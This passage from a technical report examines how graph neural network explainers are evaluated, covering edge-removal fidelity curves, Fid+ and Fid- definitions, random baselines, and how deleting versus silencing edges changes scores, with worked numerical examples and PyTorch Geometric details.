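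| LRP | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.992 |

On the sparse Cora and PubMed graphs, most scores were nearly perfect before the correction. On OGBN-ArXiv, which is larger and denser, the correction raised Deconvolution's score from 0.657 to 0.962. GNNExplainer gained little because it tends to highlight the entire misleading path, including the edge from c to the target, which leaves the correction nothing to change.

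The random graphs had 1,000 nodes and, on average, about 5, 10 or 50 neighbours per node. In the densest graphs, LRP and Deconvolution did worse than integrated gradients even after the correction, because many of their scores were too close to zero for the computer to represent the differences. Nerini and colleagues traced this to the size of the model's weights. The sigmoid may be part of the reason. If a node's margin is 20, the slope of the sigmoid is about two billionths, so an explainer that multiplies by this slope gets tiny numbers. Multiplying the weights by 0.25 reduces the margin to 5 and raises the slope to 0.007 without changing any predicted class. Scaling down the weights brought LRP and Deconvolution close to integrated gradients.

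The number of optimization steps also mattered. Nerini and colleagues ran GNNExplainer for 10,000 steps because its results kept improving, whereas Zhao and colleagues ran it for 100, so some of its poor results elsewhere may come from stopping too early. Nerini and colleagues left out a fifth explainer, SubgraphX, because it was much slower and gave worse results. They suggest this is because it selects nodes and returns all the edges between them.

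This benchmark removes the doubt about what the GNN uses, but its scores still depend on how importance is defined. In the one-layer example, removing the edge from the blue neighbour raises the score from 0.88 to 0.95. The edge affects the output, but it counts as irrelevant under the definition because removing it cannot overturn the prediction. An explainer that ranks edges by the size of their effect in either direction could lose points for including it.

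The GNN is also much simpler than those people usually want to explain: it has two layers, hand-set weights and no attention, and it only classifies nodes. Nerini and colleagues leave link prediction, graph classification and attention to future work. GNNExplainer scored at least 0.95 on the citation networks here, but in Fontanesi and colleagues' tests on trained GNNs it was often closer to a random explainer than to CAM or integrated gradients. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests on trained GNNs scored nodes and used an oracle that may have been wrong for some of the GNNs. But they suggest that an explainer can recover label propagation almost perfectly and still be unreliable on a GNN that has learned its own rule.

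## How an edge-removal fidelity curve is built

An edge-removal curve needs only the trained GNN and an explainer's ranking of the edges, not oracle edges. If the GNN relies on the top-ranked edges, deleting them should change its output more than deleting other edges would.

### The procedure

Di Mauro and colleagues describe the test in enough detail to reproduce it. For graph classification, the steps are:

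1. Run the trained GNN on the intact graph and note the class it predicts. This class stays the target throughout.
2. Run the explainer once and sort the edges from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Choose the removal sizes, either a number of edges k or a share q of all edges. Di Mauro and colleagues use shares of 0, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, rounded up to a whole edge.
4. For each size, delete that many edges from the top of the ranking and run the GNN again without retraining it.
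5. Subtract the new output for the target class from the original output to get the drop.
6. Average the drops over many graphs and plot the average against the removal size.

Step 1 fixes the class because the GNN's most probable class can change as edges are removed. Suppose the probabilities of three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before a deletion and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after it. The probability of the original class has dropped by 0.5. An evaluator who used the new top class instead would compare 0.7 with 0.7 and record no change.

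The output in step 5 can be a probability, a logit (the raw score for a class before the GNN converts scores to probabilities) or a margin (the logit minus a combined score for the other classes). If two classes have logits of 8 and 0, the predicted class has a probability of 0.9997. A deletion that lowers the 8 to 4 halves the logit but reduces the probability by only 0.018, so a probability curve can stay nearly flat even when deletions remove much of the evidence for the class. If a deletion instead lowers both logits by 4, the logit curve drops by 4, although the probability and the margin don't change.

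The evaluator must also decide what counts as one edge. If they rank the two stored directions of an edge separately, one may be deleted while the other remains. The alternative is to add the two scores and delete both directions together. Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choices of output and edge unit can each change which ranking is judged better.

The curve also needs a rule for ranking edges with negative scores. Di Mauro and colleagues sort by signed score, so edges that count against the predicted class come last. Akkas and Azad (2024), in *GNNShap*, rank edges by the absolute size of their Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the edges according to their average contributions. An edge with a value of −0.4 ranks above one with 0.3. Deleting the negative edge would usually raise the output, so they record the absolute change instead of the drop.

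### The area under the curve

To compare explainers with a single number, researchers compute the area under the curve. Using the trapezoidal rule, they multiply the width of each step by the average of the drops at its two ends, then add the products. The table shows two rankings of the same edges.

| Share removed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, ranking A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
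| Drop, ranking B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The area for A is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.35 + 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.80/2) = 0.215. The same sum for B gives 0.175. A therefore ranks higher by area, but an evaluator who removed only 10% of the edges would prefer B, whose drop at that point is six times as large. The ranking by area also depends on where the curves stop. If they ended at 0.3, B would have the larger area, 0.085 compared with 0.070 for A.

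Ranking B is more useful to someone who will look at only a few edges, while ranking A is better at capturing most of what the GNN depends on within half the graph. Di Mauro and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a larger area means a better explanation.

The scale of the area also varies between papers. Di Mauro and colleagues leave it unnormalized, so its maximum is 0.45 with drops of at most 1 and the grid above. Other papers put the number of edges on the horizontal axis, which produces areas above 1.

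### Accuracy curves on Tree-Grid and Graph-SST5

Zhao and colleagues plot accuracy instead of the drop in output, so a good explanation makes their curve fall quickly. They ran each experiment three times and averaged over all instances. On both Tree-Grid and Graph-SST5, accuracy fell much faster with the modified GNNExplainer and PGExplainer than with the originals. The modification that uses cluster centres did better than a simpler one that compares the GNN's internal representations directly.

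This is evidence that the modified explainers find edges the GNN depends on more, but accuracy is a coarse measure. With two classes, deleting edges can cut the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing accuracy.

Accuracy on Graph-SST5 also has little room to fall. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), who built the dataset for their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, report an accuracy of 44.3% for a two-layer GCN, and random guessing among the five classes would give 20%. If Zhao and colleagues' three-layer GCN did about as well, it misclassified more than half of the sentences before they removed any edges. Deleting edges can correct some of those errors, which pushes the curve up. The sentences are also short, averaging about 20 words and therefore about 19 grammatical links, so removing five edges deletes roughly a quarter of the links in a typical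 graph.

### Fid+ and Fid-

Each point on a removal curve is a Fid+ score for an explanation of that size. Yuan and colleagues give Fid+ and Fid- in two forms. In the probability form, p is the probability of the originally predicted class:

Fid+ = average of ( p on the full graph − p on the graph without the explanation )

Fid- = average of ( p on the full graph − p on the explanation alone )

The accuracy form replaces p with 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A good explanation has a high Fid+, because removing it lowers p substantially, and a Fid- near zero, because keeping only the explanation barely changes p. Fid- is negative if p is higher for the explanation alone than for the full graph.

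The table gives made-up probabilities for four graphs in a two-class problem.

| Graph | Full graph | Without the explanation | Explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

In the probability form, Fid+ is (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15)/4 = 0.25. The accuracy form counts a changed prediction as wrong, and Fid+ is 0.50 because the predictions for graphs 1 and 4 change when their probabilities fall below 0.5. Graph 2 loses more probability than graph 4 but adds nothing to the accuracy form. In the probability form, Fid- is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.10)/4, or about 0.01. Akkas and Azad average the absolute values of the differences, which would give 0.06 here.

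The accuracy form also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. Amara and colleagues compare predictions with the true label when the aim is to explain the phenomenon, and with the GNN's original prediction when the aim is to explain the model. Suppose a GNN wrongly classifies a biology paper as physics, and deleting the explanation's edges changes the prediction to chemistry. Accuracy against the true label stays the same because both predictions are wrong, but accuracy against the original prediction falls, so the explanation counts as necessary.

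PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*) computes only the accuracy form and rejects regression models. It can also use soft masks. To remove an explanation, it weights each edge by one minus its mask value, so an edge with a score of 0.6 stays in the graph with a weight of 0.4. Unless the user first converts the scores to zeros and ones, the function may compute Fid+ without deleting any edges.

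### Controlling for size

*Zorro* (2021) points out that an explanation consisting of the entire input gets the maximum Fid+. Evaluators therefore report sparsity, the share of the graph's edges that the explanation leaves out. An explanation with 6 of a graph's 40 edges has a sparsity of 0.85. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing Fid+ and Fid- only at equal sparsity, and *FlowX* (2022) does the same because higher sparsity tends to lower Fid+ and raise Fid-.

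Equal sparsity can still be unfair across graphs, according to a later survey also titled *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022). At a sparsity of 0.7, an explanation of a BA-2Motifs graph with 26 edges has about eight edges, enough for the six-edge house and two more. An explanation of a molecule with 31 bonds has about nine, although an NO₂ group contains only two. The explainer has to include the other seven even if they are irrelevant.

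Amara and colleagues instead fix the number of edges, usually at ten, arguing that people can't read large explanations. The problem with a fixed number is that it removes a larger share of a small computation graph than of a large one. In Akkas and Azad's experiments, the computation graphs of the explained nodes average 25 edges on CiteSeer, a citation network, and 858 on a network of Facebook pages. Removing the top ten edges for Fid+ therefore deletes about 40% of an average computation graph on CiteSeer but about 1% on Facebook.

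Akkas and Azad report Fid- at 30% sparsity, which means that the explanation keeps 70% of the edges. A low Fid- in this setting shows that an explainer can identify edges that hardly matter, but not that a small explanation is sufficient. Akkas and Azad also plot both measures at several explanation sizes, which is more informative than either fixed setting.

*GStarX* (2022) adjusts the score for the size of the explanation. It multiplies Fid+ by the share of the graph outside the explanation and Fid- by the share inside it. A Fid+ of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.4 if the explanation contains 20% of the graph and 0.25 if it contains half. *GStarX* then reverses the sign of the adjusted Fid-, rescales both numbers to between 0 and 1, and takes their harmonic mean, an average that is low if either number is low.

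However, the rescaling narrows the range of scores. A tiny explanation with a Fid+ of 1 and a Fid- of 0 gets about 0.67, and one with 0 on both gets 0.5. *GStarX* reports each method's best score among eight sparsities, which also hides how much the score depends on explanation size.

### The characterization score

Amara and colleagues combine the two measures in a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-. With equal weights, it is:

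characterization = 2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid-) / ( Fid+ + 1 − Fid- )

An explanation with a Fid+ of 0.6 and a Fid- of 0.1 scores 0.72. If Fid+ falls to 0.1 while Fid- stays the same, the score falls to 0.18, so an explanation that is sufficient but not necessary does badly.

Amara and colleagues also mention the area under a curve of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-. PyTorch Geometric implements this as the area under the ratio Fid+/(1 − Fid-), but a higher ratio does not mean a better explanation. With a Fid+ of 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 if the explanation always preserves the prediction, and 5 if it preserves the prediction only 10% of the time.

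### Papers that swap the names

The meaning of Fid+ varies between papers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses Fid+ for a test that starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features back, and Fid- for removing edges in order of importance. Zhao and colleagues' removal curves would therefore measure Fid- as the survey defines it, but Fid+ as Yuan and colleagues define it.

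*QGShap* also reverses the names, defining Fid+ as the probability of the predicted class with only the top nodes kept, minus its probability on the full graph. With two classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5 on the full graph, so Fid+ cannot exceed 0.5. The paper reports a Fid+ of 1.00 on Bridge, a two-class dataset, so the calculation must have differed from the printed definition.

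Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, first describe Fid+ as the effect of removing the important parts of the graph, but then define it as the effect of keeping only those parts. They use the reversed quantities in the usual characterization formula. If their code follows the printed definitions, a perfectly necessary and sufficient explanation would score zero, the worst score, and the example that scored 0.72 above would score 0.16. Readers comparing published numbers should check whether each formula removes the explanation or keeps only the explanation.

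### Why the test needs a random ranking

Deleting edges can change a GNN's output even if those edges aren't especially important, partly because the remaining graph may look unlike anything in the training data. A drop of 0.5 therefore supports an explanation only if deleting the same number of random edges causes a much smaller drop.

Yuan and colleagues ran this comparison by giving edges random importance scores. The table shows their results on BA-2Motifs at a sparsity of 0.7, where Fid+ is measured by removing 30% of the graph. The characterization scores are calculated from their averages.

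| Explainer | Fid+ | Fid- | Characterization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.864 | 0.069 | 0.90 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.497 | 0.534 | 0.48 |
| Random scores | 0.490 | 0.539 | 0.47 |
| PGExplainer | 0.113 | 0.023 | 0.20 |

GNNExplainer's Fid+ of 0.497 is only slightly higher than that of random scores. PGExplainer has the lowest Fid- of the methods tested on this dataset and a Fid+ far below random, so keeping only the edges it selects preserves the prediction, but removing them changes it little. On Graph-SST5, GNNExplainer's Fid+ is 0.144, compared with 0.142 for random scores.

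Explainers generally beat random scores, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the fidelity measures are correct. This is weak evidence, since it shows only that the measures respond to something in the rankings.

In *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021) tested edge rankings, including a random one, on three real graphs. The graphs were Cora, whose edges are citations; Coauthor, whose edges join co-authors; and Amazon, whose edges join products often bought together. For a GCN trained on each graph, they deleted the five top-ranked edges one at a time, recorded the drop in output after each deletion, and computed the area under the resulting curve. If the output is a probability, the largest possible area is 4.5.

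| Ranking | Cora | Coauthor | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-edge removal | 2.14 | 1.59 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 2.13 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Saliency maps | 1.78 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |

Single-edge removal scores each edge by how much the output drops when that edge alone is deleted. It does well here partly because the test also removes edges. LIME weakens random groups of edges and fits a linear model to the outputs. It gives nearly the same result and takes 79 seconds on Amazon, compared with 705 for single-edge removal. Saliency maps use gradients, and Grad-CAM combines gradients with the GNN's internal representations.

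Grad-CAM's 0.21 on Cora is only slightly above the random ranking's 0.18 in the bottom row, so its ranking carries almost no signal. The areas on Amazon are small for every method, probably because its nodes have many more edges, so five deletions remove only a small part of the evidence.

These rankings also differ from those on the synthetic benchmark BA-Shapes, where Kasanishi and colleagues measured the share of house edges among the top five edges. Their own run of GNNExplainer scored 0.87 and LIME scored 0.67, but on all three real graphs LIME's area is at least two and a half times GNNExplainer's.

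A random baseline also helps when comparing models instead of explainers. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight graph-learning methods on eight node-classification datasets, scoring edges with the same gradient-based method throughout. For each test node, they computed the characterization score of the top 10% of edges within two steps and subtracted the score of randomly chosen edges. They multiplied this difference by 100, so zero means no better than random.

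GFT, a graph foundation model (a model pretrained on many graphs and then adapted to new ones), had the highest average, 31.3. GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, averaged 27.2, and GIT, another foundation model, averaged 24.3. The other five averaged 14 or less. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few of the methods consistently produce edge scores that beat random deletion.

The weaker methods' advantages over random were mostly small or unstable rather than negative. For a GCN on Citeseer, the advantage was 5.4, with a standard deviation of 5.7 across five runs. For GraphMAE, a method pretrained without labels, it was 1.2 on Tolokers. The gradients may still be right when the advantage is small, because the model may rely mainly on node features, or on so many edges that no 10% of them matters much more than the rest.

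### When a correct explanation scores zero

Suppose a GNN labels a graph positive if it contains a house or a grid, and one graph contains both. The graph has 40 edges, of which 6 belong to the house, 12 to the grid and 22 to neither. The GNN gives the positive class a probability of 0.95 if at least one motif is intact and 0.05 if neither is.

The house alone is a true cause of the prediction. Removing it leaves the grid, so the probability stays at 0.95 and Fid+ is zero. Keeping only the house also gives 0.95, so Fid- is zero, the best possible value. The characterization score is zero because Fid+ is zero. The grid alone gets the same three scores, and a set of irrelevant edges would also have a Fid+ of zero. Only an explanation that includes edges from both motifs can have a positive Fid+.

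This redundancy also affects explainers that score edges by deleting them one at a time. Each deletion leaves at least one motif intact, so all 40 edges get the same score of zero. LIME can do better because it weakens several edges at once.

A removal curve avoids part of the problem because it keeps deleting edges until both motifs are gone, but it can favour a ranking that puts most of the motif edges last. Suppose removing a single edge stops the GNN from recognizing a motif. One explainer ranks all the house edges first, then all the grid edges, then the rest. Another ranks one house edge and one grid edge first, then the 22 irrelevant edges, then the remaining 16 motif edges. The curve favours the second explainer because its first two deletions break both motifs.

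The probability drops after the seventh deletion for the complete ranking and after the second for the other ranking, which places 22 irrelevant edges above most of the motif edges. With removal shares from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, the second ranking scores higher, with an area under the fidelity curve of 0.405 against 0.315 for the complete ranking. With the edges of both motifs as the oracle, however, its AUROC is only 0.11, while the complete ranking has an AUROC of 1.

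Redundant evidence is probably common in real graphs. A GNN may assign a paper to a topic because dozens of its neighbours are on that topic, and deleting ten citations leaves the others in place. Amara and colleagues found that most of the explainers they tested on ten real datasets produced sufficient explanations, but only three reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of their four settings. When Akkas and Azad removed the ten top-ranked edges, the predicted probability changed by an average of at most 0.23 on any of six datasets, even for the best explainer. Low scores like these may come from poor explainers, redundancy in the graphs, or both, and Fid+ alone cannot distinguish these causes.

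## What removing an edge changes inside the model

To draw a removal curve, an evaluator removes edges and reruns the GNN. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two ways to remove an edge, which can give different outputs in many GNNs. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the GNN recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, including node degrees and attention weights. Message silencing keeps the edge but sets its message to zero, so all the other weights stay the same.

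### The two operations at a single node

In the smallest example, a node v receives messages from a, b and c. The layer divides each message by the number of incoming edges, so each has a weight of 1/3. Deleting the edges from a and b leaves v with one incoming edge, so the weight on c's message rises to 1. If those edges are silenced instead, the weight stays at 1/3.

If the three messages are 3, 6 and 9, v's aggregated message is 6 in the intact graph, 9 after deletion and 3 after silencing. The same two edges therefore appear to lower this value in the deletion test and raise it in the silencing test.

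The effect of removing an edge depends on the architecture. In the example from the start of the report, v holds 1 and its neighbours a, b and c hold 4, 6 and 8. The table gives the new value at v when we remove the edge from a.

| GNN | Intact | Edge from a silenced | Edge from a deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| GCN | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GAT | 4.30 | 1.50 | 5.00 |

In the GCN, deletion lowers v's degree from 4 to 3, which raises the weights on the remaining messages and offsets part of the loss. In the GAT, the edge from a had 70% of the attention. Silencing it cuts the value by 2.8, but deleting it redistributes its attention among the other three inputs, and the value rises. An evaluator who used deletion would therefore record a negative drop for the edge that supplied 65% of the original total.

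Deleting an edge can also change messages on other edges that carry no information from the deleted one. This is why edge 3–4 was a borderline case in the row of five nodes, where a two-layer GCN classifies node 1. Silencing the edge has no effect on node 1, but deleting it raises the weight on node 3's message to node 2 from 0.33 to 0.41.

Deletion suits questions about the graph, such as what the GNN would predict if one paper had not cited another, while silencing suits questions about the computation, such as how much the prediction relies on the information that arrives through that citation. Di Mauro and colleagues do not recommend either operation in general. Deletion can produce implausible molecules, and silencing can produce internal states that never occurred in training.

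### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the operations give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions and the readout depends only on the final node representations:

- The aggregation absorbs zeros, meaning that adding a zero message never changes the result. A sum does this. A mean does not, since the mean of 9 is 9 but the mean of 9, 0 and 0 is 3.
- The coefficient on each surviving message does not depend on which other edges exist.

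The proof goes layer by layer. Both runs start from the same node features, so they compute the same messages in the first layer. The second condition ensures that the surviving messages keep their coefficients after deletion, and the first ensures that the zeros left by silencing make no difference. Each node therefore has the same representation in both runs after this layer, and the same argument applies to the next.

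GIN meets both conditions because it takes a sum with every coefficient equal to one. GCN fails the second condition because its coefficients depend on node degrees. GATv2, a revision of GAT, also fails the second because its attention weights must add up to one over the edges present. Mean aggregation fails the first.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a layer multiplies each message by the number of incoming edges and then takes the mean, it violates two conditions, but the violations cancel and the operations still agree.

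For layers that sum their messages, the gap in the first layer is the sum, over the surviving messages, of each message times the change in its coefficient. In the GAT example, the three surviving messages add up to 15 and each one's weight rises from 0.1 to 1/3, so the gap is 15 × (1/3 − 0.1) = 3.5, the difference between 5.0 and 1.5. A larger change in the coefficients does not always produce a larger gap, because messages with opposite signs can cancel.

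To check that the failures matter in practice, Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible set of removed edges on a small irregular graph, using untrained GNNs. The largest logit difference between the two operations was 0.605 for GCN, 0.715 for GATv2, 0.410 for GraphSAGE with mean aggregation, and zero for GIN and GraphSAGE with sum aggregation. With random weights, this test can show only that a gap can occur, so evidence about trained models has to come from their main experiment.

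### Rankings built and scored both ways

An explainer also perturbs the model while it works out its scores, so the choice between the operations comes up twice, once for the explainer and once for the evaluator. Di Mauro and colleagues crossed the two choices on nine graph-classification datasets. Four are the synthetic ones described earlier. The others are MUTAG, Mutagenicity, the toxicity dataset Tox21, BACE (molecules labelled by whether they inhibit an enzyme) and Reddit-Binary, a social-network benchmark. The procedure was:

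1. For each combination of dataset and architecture, train ten GNNs with different random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, 40 in all.
2. Put a gate between 0 and 1 on every directed edge and use integrated gradients to score the edges, following the output as the gates open. Do this twice. In one version the gate acts before the GNN computes degrees or attention, which corresponds to deletion. In the other it multiplies the finished message, which corresponds to silencing.
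3. Score each of the two rankings twice, once by deleting the top-ranked edges and once by silencing them, using the area under the removal curve for the logit of the originally predicted class.

They covered 22 combinations and up to 50 test graphs per trained model. The nine with GIN served as controls, since by the theorem the operations must agree there. The largest difference among these was about 0.00001, which is rounding error. Tox21's classifiers were too weak to use, which left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2.

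The table gives the results for these 11. "Deletion lead" is the area for the deletion-built ranking minus the area for the silencing-built one when the evaluator deletes edges. "Silencing lead" is the reverse difference when the evaluator silences edges. If both are positive, each ranking has the larger area under the operation used to build it. The last two columns repeat the comparison for GNNExplainer.

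| Dataset | GNN | Deletion lead, integrated gradients | Silencing lead, integrated gradients | Deletion lead, GNNExplainer | Silencing lead, GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
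| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

With integrated gradients, each ranking scores better under its own operation in nine of the 11 combinations, so switching operations would reverse which ranking scores better in those nine. The curves run from 0 to 50% of edges removed, so dividing an area by 0.5 gives the average gap in logits, which is about three on BA-MultiShapes but only about 0.3 for GATv2 on MUTAG.

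The test for dependence on the operation is the sum of the two leads. A positive sum means that the deletion-built ranking compares better with its rival under deletion than under silencing. The sum is positive in 10 of the 11, with all ten seeds agreeing on the sign in each. One of those 10 is Synth-Dist, where the silencing-built ranking leads under both operations, but by 1.243 under silencing and only 0.112 under deletion.

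The exception is BA-2Motifs, where the sum averages −0.263, with a 95% interval from −0.561 to 0.064. The sum differs by depth, at 0.43 for two-layer GCNs and −0.92 for four-layer ones.

These results make it harder to compare explainers. If one explainer deletes edges internally, another silences messages, and the evaluator scores both by deleting edges, part of the first one's advantage may come from using the same operation as the test. The size of that effect is unknown outside this experiment, which covers only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues say that they extended the set of datasets and chose the logit as the main output after an earlier, discarded run, so this was not a clean preregistered test.

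### GNNExplainer gives a weaker result

GNNExplainer can likewise apply its mask to finished messages or before the GNN computes degrees and attention. Di Mauro and colleagues built edge rankings both ways. Each ranking scored higher than the other when edges were removed by its own operation in only four of the 11 dataset and model combinations: MUTAG and Mutagenicity with GCN, and Mutagenicity and BACE with GATv2.

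Unstable rankings are a likely reason. Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times per graph, with 100 steps per run, and the rankings of the same graph were often only weakly correlated. In a separate pilot, the rankings had not settled even after 1,600 steps. A difference between two constructions is hard to detect when repeated runs of one construction vary this much. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

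A simpler check avoids the problem by holding the ranking fixed. Each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer was scored by both deletion and silencing, and the areas were compared. They differed reliably in seven of the 11 combinations, with silencing giving the larger area in five and deletion in two. Silencing gave an area 0.21 larger on Mutagenicity with GCN, but 0.60 smaller on Reddit-Binary. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the choice of operation by adding a constant.

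### Logit, margin or probability

The verdict can also depend on which output the evaluator records. Di Mauro and colleagues computed the logit, the margin and the probability from the same runs. The comparison depended on the operation in ten combinations for the logit, nine for the margin and ten for the probability, but the ten for the logit were not the same as the ten for the probability. On SPMotif, the sum of the two leads falls from 0.497 on the logit to 0.015 on the margin, and it is not distinguishable from zero on either the margin or the probability. On BA-2Motifs, the sum is negative on the logit but reliably positive, at 0.043, on the probability.

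In the other combinations, the margin result is roughly twice the logit result, as we would expect if one logit in a two-class model falls by as much as the other rises. On SPMotif, the choice of operation may instead shift all the class logits together, which would change each logit but not the margin.

For a single graph with two classes, the margin and the probability always rise and fall together, but their average drops over several graphs can rank two explainers differently. Suppose the intact margins of two graphs are 10 and 1. Removing the edges that one explainer picks lowers them to 4 and 0.5, which changes neither prediction. Removing the edges that another picks lowers them to 9 and −1, which changes the second graph's prediction. The first explainer has the larger average drop in margin, 3.25 against 1.5. The second has the larger average drop in probability, 0.23 against 0.06,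 because the first graph's probability stays above 0.98 in both cases.

One of Di Mauro and colleagues' own comparisons shows a similar split. They removed equal numbers of edges chosen by GNNExplainer and by SubgraphX from molecules in Mutagenicity. With a GCN, removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class more often, by 7.2 percentage points. The drops in probability also differed reliably between the two explainers, by 0.03, but the drops in logit and margin did not.

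### One direction of an edge or both

Removing only one of an edge's two stored directions leaves the other in the graph, so the edge is not fully removed.

Whether directed edges or whole edges are removed also changes how much of the graph a given removal percentage affects. A molecule with 31 bonds has 62 directed edges, so removing half of them could cut one direction of every bond, or both directions of about half the bonds. These change the model's computation in very different ways, but both appear at 50% on the curve.

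In their main analysis, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked directed edges. When they added the two scores for each bond and removed both directions together, each ranking did better under its own operation in all 11 combinations, up from nine. On BA-2Motifs, the sum of the two leads rose from −0.263 to 0.332. They recommend stating the operation, output, target class and unit of removal with every fidelity score, and scoring with both operations when the research question does not determine which to use.

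### Weakening an edge instead of removing it

Many explainers return a soft mask, and some evaluators apply it directly. A weight of 0.5 does not generally halve an edge's effect. In a two-layer GNN, a node's information can travel to a neighbour and come back over the same edge. If both directions have a weight of 0.5 in both layers, a quarter of that information returns.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* points out that even a linear GNN can respond nonlinearly to an edge's weight when that weight applies in more than one layer. If the weight applies in one layer only, the response is linear, and the edge's gradient equals the change in output from removing the edge from that layer. An evaluator could also remove an edge from only some layers, which tests a particular route through the network rather than the edge as a whole.

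Messages can also be replaced with a learned baseline instead of zero. GraphMask, an explainer described in *Probing GNN Explainers*, does this for the edges in each layer that it identifies as unnecessary to the GNN. Another option is to set the features of excluded nodes to zero and leave the edges in place. This is the default setting for SubgraphX ("zero_filling") in DIG, a software library for graph learning. In a GCN, those nodes still count towards their neighbours' degrees.

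### Nodes left without edges

Silencing all of a node's edges and deleting them both isolate the node, but they weight its own representation differently. In a GCN, a node with three edges gives its own representation a weight of 1/4. Silencing all three edges leaves this weight at 1/4, while deleting them raises it to 1 because only the node's connection to itself remains.

In graph classification, the evaluator must also decide whether an isolated node still counts in the readout. Suppose a 25-node graph has five isolated house nodes, each with a final value of 2, and 20 other nodes, each with a value of 1. The sum over all nodes is 30 and the mean is 1.2. Without the isolated nodes, the sum is 20 and the mean is 1. Di Mauro and colleagues keep every node and use a sum, so their results do not show how much this choice matters.

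### What PyTorch Geometric does by default

The edge weights that PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function uses to remove an explanation silence messages. They do not change degrees or attention. The function works as follows:

1. The function attaches the weights to the GNN's layers but passes in the full list of edges, as the code in PyTorch Geometric's *explainer.py* shows. Every message-passing layer gets the same weights unless the user has switched this off for a layer, according to PyTorch Geometric's *utils.py*.
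2. Each layer computes its coefficients from the full list. A GCN layer counts all the edges when it works out degrees (PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv* has the calculation), and a GATv2 layer shares its attention among all the neighbours, as in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gatv2_conv*.
3. The layer multiplies each finished message by its weight. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, a node's automatically added connection to itself always gets a weight of 1, so the node keeps its own information.

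PyTorch Geometric's documentation page *torch_geometric.explain* lists three ways to convert a soft mask, but the library uses none of them by default. The "topk" option keeps the highest values and sets the rest to zero, so a selected edge with a score below 1 still carries part of its message after removal. Only "hard" and "topk_hard" turn the scores into zeros and ones. All three treat the two directions of an edge separately, so the top ten entries may cover five to ten undirected edges.

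The main GNNExplainer example in PyTorch Geometric's tutorial, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, sets no conversion and also uses a node feature mask. If a user passes its explanation to the fidelity function, Fid+ weakens the features and edges together, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the edges alone. Di Mauro and colleagues turned off the feature mask for their GNNExplainer runs.

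PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function records only changes of class, but the library also has an "unfaithfulness" function that compares all the class probabilities. It computes 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If running the model on only the explanation changes a two-class prediction from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, Fid- is zero but unfaithfulness is 0.20.

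To delete edges structurally, users can build a smaller graph and run the GNN on it. PyTorch Geometric's `get_complement_subgraph`, in *explanation.py*, keeps only the edges whose mask value is exactly zero. Users have to convert a soft mask first, because one with no exact zeros would make the method delete every edge. The method keeps isolated nodes unless the explanation includes a node mask, in which case it drops every node with a nonzero score.

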